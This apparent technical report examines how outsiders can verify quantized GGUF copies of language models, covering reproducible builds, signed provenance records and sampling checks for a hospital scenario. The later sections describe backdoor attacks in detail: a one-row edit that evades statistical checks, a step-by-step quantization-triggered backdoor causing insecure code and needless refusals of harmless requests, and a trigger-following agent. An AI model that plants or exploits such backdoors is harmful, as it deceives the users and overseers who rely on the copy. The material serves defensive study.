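In continuous tests of Debian, a widely used version of Linux, more than 96% of packages come out identical when developers build them twice under deliberately different conditions. An outsider can therefore rebuild such a package and compare the result with the published one. In August 2026, Liu and Tsai took the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face to find out how many popular quantized models allow the same check. Two repositories contained no GGUF weights. For each of the other 198, they examined the model card and the header of one file.

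| What an outsider could find | Repositories |
|---|---|
| The source weights and any importance matrix | 148 |
| The version of llama.cpp | 19 |
| The compiler, processor type or rounding setting used to build the converter | 0 |
| Everything needed for an exact rebuild | 0 |

The figure of 148 is generous because the parent's weights count as the source for a fine-tuned model. The count falls to 111 if the repository itself must include a full-precision GGUF file.

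The zero is partly due to the file format. GGUF has no field for the build environment, so a publisher would have to describe it on the model card, and none of the 198 did so fully. The zero also measures what publishers disclose, and many of these files may still be possible to rebuild.

Liu and Tsai tested this on four repositories from one publisher, each with a model in two formats. Using only the information on the model cards, they rebuilt one of the eight files exactly. They then supplied two missing details:

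- **The rounding setting.** The PC already rounded twice by default, so this mattered only on the Apple computer.
- **The full recipe.** "Q4_K_M" stands for a standard mix of precisions, but the publisher had stored some parts of the newer models more precisely. The file's header lists the precision of each part.

With both details, seven of the eight files matched bit for bit on the PC. On the Apple computer, five matched, and two more differed only in how they stored blocks of zeros. The eighth file came from an older version of llama.cpp, whose output also depends on the processor's instruction set. None of the six setups tested reproduced it.

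Running the model on the sample text that the publisher had linked did not recreate the importance matrix exactly. All 186 entries differed, typically by about 0.005%, yet using the new matrix changed 141 of the 335 tensors in the finished model. A publisher therefore has to supply the matrix itself, because the text is not enough to recreate it.

The test was favourable because the publisher discloses more than most. It covered Qwen models and one IBM Granite model, whose two files also matched once Liu and Tsai had the recipe. They did not test quantization methods that run on GPUs, which may be harder to reproduce. Nobody knows how many of the remaining repositories could be rebuilt by guessing the settings.

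### What the converter's signature proves

The volunteer could sign the quantized copy, but that would prove only who made it, since a backdoored copy can carry an equally valid signature. The volunteer could also add a lineage claim that includes Alder's root hash, but the hospital would still have only the volunteer's word that the copy came from those weights.

The hospital might instead convert Alder's model itself and accept the volunteer's copy if the differences were small. Liu and Tsai found that this leaves too much room for tampering. In the model with 1.5 billion weights, a checker who allowed for ordinary differences between machines could miss about two million small random edits.

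A targeted attack needs to change far fewer numbers. Liu and Tsai changed only the row of numbers that represents one word, and kept each change too small for the checker to detect. The altered model completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". None of their three statistical checks detected the edits, and only an exact match rules out edits like these.

### A record that others can recompute

Liu and Tsai propose that the converter sign a record of everything that went into the copy. For the hospital's copy it might contain the following:

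| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source weights | Alder's release, root hash 41d7 |
| Recipe | The precision of every tensor |
| Calibration data | The importance matrix and its hash |
| Build environment | The llama.cpp version, compiler, processor type and rounding setting |
| Other parts | Hashes of the tokenizer, chat template and metadata |
| Result | The hash of the finished file |

Anyone can then repeat the conversion and compare the result with the last entry. Several independent groups could do this and publish signed results in a transparency log, so the hospital would not have to do it itself. One honest group is enough to expose an altered copy, if the same settings always produce the same bytes.

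In practice, a converter first turns the developer's weights into a full-precision GGUF file and then quantizes that file. A complete check has to cover both steps. Liu and Tsai reproduced the first step exactly for the one model they tried.

SLSA's provenance format can record all of this information but does not require it, and the IETF draft on model lifecycles does not call for the calibration data.

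### Checking a random sample

Repeating the whole conversion takes time and a large download, so a checker might prefer to recompute a random sample of blocks. Suppose a file has N blocks and someone has altered m of them. One random check misses the altered blocks with probability 1 − m/N, so the chance that k checks all miss them is about:

(1 − m/N)ᵏ

With a million blocks and 100 altered, each check has a 99.99% chance of finding nothing. To detect the tampering 95% of the time, the checker needs 0.9999ᵏ = 0.05, which gives k ≈ 30,000, or 3% of the file. The number rises steeply as the attacker alters fewer blocks:

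| Altered blocks out of 1,000,000 | Checks for 95% detection |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 300 |
| 1,000 | About 3,000 |
| 100 | About 30,000 |
| 10 | About 259,000 |
| 1 | 950,000 |

The last two rows use the exact formula, which accounts for the checker never examining the same block twice. The attack on the word "hot" changed only one row of numbers, which fills just a few blocks, so a sample would have to include much of the file to find the change reliably.

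Sampling does not save much work either. A model with 7 billion weights has about 27 million superblocks, and detecting changes to 100 of them would take about 800,000 checks. The checker would also have to download all 14 GB of source weights to confirm that they match Alder's hash, so it is simpler to rebuild the whole file.

### Exact copies that do not work

A faithful copy of a model can still be useless. In *Broken on Arrival*, Patodiya (2026) tested 305 files from Ollama's official library on programming tasks, and seven solved at most six of 164. Patodiya rebuilt five of the seven from the original developers' weights and every tensor matched, so nobody had corrupted or altered those five files.

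The converter had compressed these models to two or three bits per weight without an importance matrix. Adding one raised a Qwen programming model's score from zero to between 76 and 113 tasks in three of its four failing formats. The same recipe without a matrix did not break a smaller Qwen model, so the recipe alone does not predict which copies will fail.

Patodiya's screening test has 15 tasks and takes about 30 seconds per file. The hospital could write a similar test with questions about patient notes and run it on every copy, including those with a perfect record.

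### Weights that turn harmful when quantized

Rebuilding also fails to expose an attack in which the converter is honest and the original weights are the trap. Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, made models that behave well at full precision and badly once someone quantizes them to GGUF. The attack works as follows:

1. The attacker fine-tunes a model to misbehave.
2. The attacker estimates how far each weight can move without changing its code. With a scale of 0.10, for example, any weight between 0.25 and 0.35 gets the code 3.
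3. The attacker trains the model to behave well again, but keeps every weight within its range. The full-precision model is now harmless, although it still converts to nearly the same codes as the harmful one.
4. The attacker publishes the full-precision model. A volunteer quantizes it in good faith, and the bad behaviour returns.

In the common GGUF formats, moving one weight can change the scale of its whole block, so the attacker cannot calculate the ranges exactly. Egashira and colleagues used cautious estimates and froze the weights that most affect the scales. Their results for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, in the Q4_K_M format, come from three separate attacks:

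| Behaviour | Original model | Attacked model, full precision | Attacked model, quantized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes code without detected security flaws | 71.5% | 99.9% | 20.0% |
| Refuses harmless requests | 0.7% | 1.4% | 24.2% |
| Mentions McDonald's | 0.1% | 0.6% | 86.9% |

At full precision, the first attacked model wrote safer code than the original, which would make it attractive to users. A single version of the attack also worked in nine GGUF formats, and in those formats only 11% to 44% of the generated code was free of detected flaws.

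Someone who rebuilt the volunteer's copy would get exactly the same harmful file. If the attacker had signed the original weights, that signature would be valid too. But the attacker must control the training of the published model, so the danger is much greater with an unknown publisher than with Alder. The attack may also take some skill, since Liu and Tsai ran the published attack code on a small model and did not get a working backdoor.

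Sometimes the server quantizes the weights as it loads them, so its files still match the signed ones but the model that runs is different. *AGENTQ* (2026) describes an AI agent with 9 billion weights that behaved normally at 16 bits but followed the attacker's trigger at 4 bits. Only a setting on the server had changed, so a signature check would pass in both cases.

*Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) points out that testing only the full-precision model misses these attacks. The hospital should put the same questions to the full-precision model and to the version it will run, and investigate any large difference. If its computers are too small for the full model, it can rent a larger one for a day. The comparison would easily reveal Egashira and colleagues' attacks, which affect ordinary requests, but would probably miss the attack in *AGENTQ* unless the questions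 included the trigger.

Adding a little random noise to the weights before quantization can push them out of the attacker's ranges. Egashira and colleagues found that this made both models they tested write safe code again, but one model needed ten times as much noise as the other, and too much noise made the models less capable. Anyone who adds noise during conversion also has to record exactly what they added, or nobody else can rebuild the copy.

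### Fine-tuned and merged models

Alder's signature does not cover Birch's radiology version of the model, just as it does not cover a quantized copy. Such descendants are very common. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traces family trees among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. The base_model tag records a model's parent, but according to *The ATOM Report* (2026) it gives only the parent's account and model name. It contains no hash, so it does not identify the exact files Birch started from.

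Rebuilding is rarely an option for a fine-tuned model, because repeating a training run seldom produces the same bits. It is more promising for merged models, which combine the weights of existing models by arithmetic, such as averaging, and may need no training. If the person who made the merge recorded the source models and the exact calculation, others could in principle repeat it as they would a quantization.

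People often quantize merged models too, so the running copy may be two steps removed from anything the original developer signed. The Darwin family of merged models had about 33,000 downloads from its makers by April 2026, according to *Darwin Family* (2026). Copies from other accounts, mostly in GGUF format, had about 63,600. Merging and quantizing would each need their own record, and a gap in either record breaks the link to the original weights.

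### Three ways to get a better copy

While converters publish so little, the hospital can avoid depending on an unknown volunteer in three ways.

| | Alder publishes signed copies | The hospital converts the model | Secure hardware converts the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence that the copy is faithful | Alder's signature | The hospital's own records | A statement signed by the hardware, with both hashes |
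| Whom the hospital must trust | Alder | Its staff and the conversion software | The hardware maker and the conversion software |
| Main cost | Alder must make and test every format | A large download and some staff time | Special machines with limited memory |
| Exposes weights prepared to turn harmful | No | No | No |

A signed copy from Alder is the easiest option for the hospital, which already has to trust Alder for the original weights. A developer can do the conversion routinely, as IBM does for its Granite language models. IBM's *gguf* describes an automated process that converts them into 15 formats and requires each converted model to run in llama.cpp before release. IBM also publishes the llama.cpp versions and many of the build settings, which helps outside checkers. But the compiler flags it lists for manual builds do not turn off the one-step calculation, so a rebuild on another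 type of processor could differ.

IBM signs all its Granite 4.0 checkpoints on Hugging Face, according to IBM's *Granite 4 bets big on small models*. IBM keeps the converted GGUF files in separate repositories, so a user of those files should check that the signature belongs to the GGUF repository.

If Alder offers no suitable copy, the hospital can check Alder's signature on the full-precision weights, convert them and sign the result with its own key. Llama.cpp quantizes models on ordinary processors, so the hospital does not need GPUs large enough to run the original. For a model with 70 billion weights, staff would have to download and store 140 GB. They should pin the version of llama.cpp, because a malicious version could alter any model it converts.

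Secure hardware is most useful when the developer keeps the original weights secret, because outsiders then can't rebuild the converted copy to check it. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a protected area of a computer that loads the weights, quantizes them and hashes both versions. It then publishes a signed statement linking the two hashes. This also works when a conversion gives different bytes each time, because nobody has to repeat it.

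In their prototype, running safety tests on a model inside the protected area cost about 2.2 times as much as on the same number of ordinary processor cores. They give no separate cost for the conversion, which is needed only once per copy. The method is less practical for Birch. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) concludes that an entire fine-tuning job for a large model would need too much memory and run too slowly inside such hardware.

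The hospital can download Alder's weights, so converting them in-house is the best choice whenever Alder has no signed copy in the right format. This takes more work than using the volunteer's file, but the hospital adopts only a few models a year.
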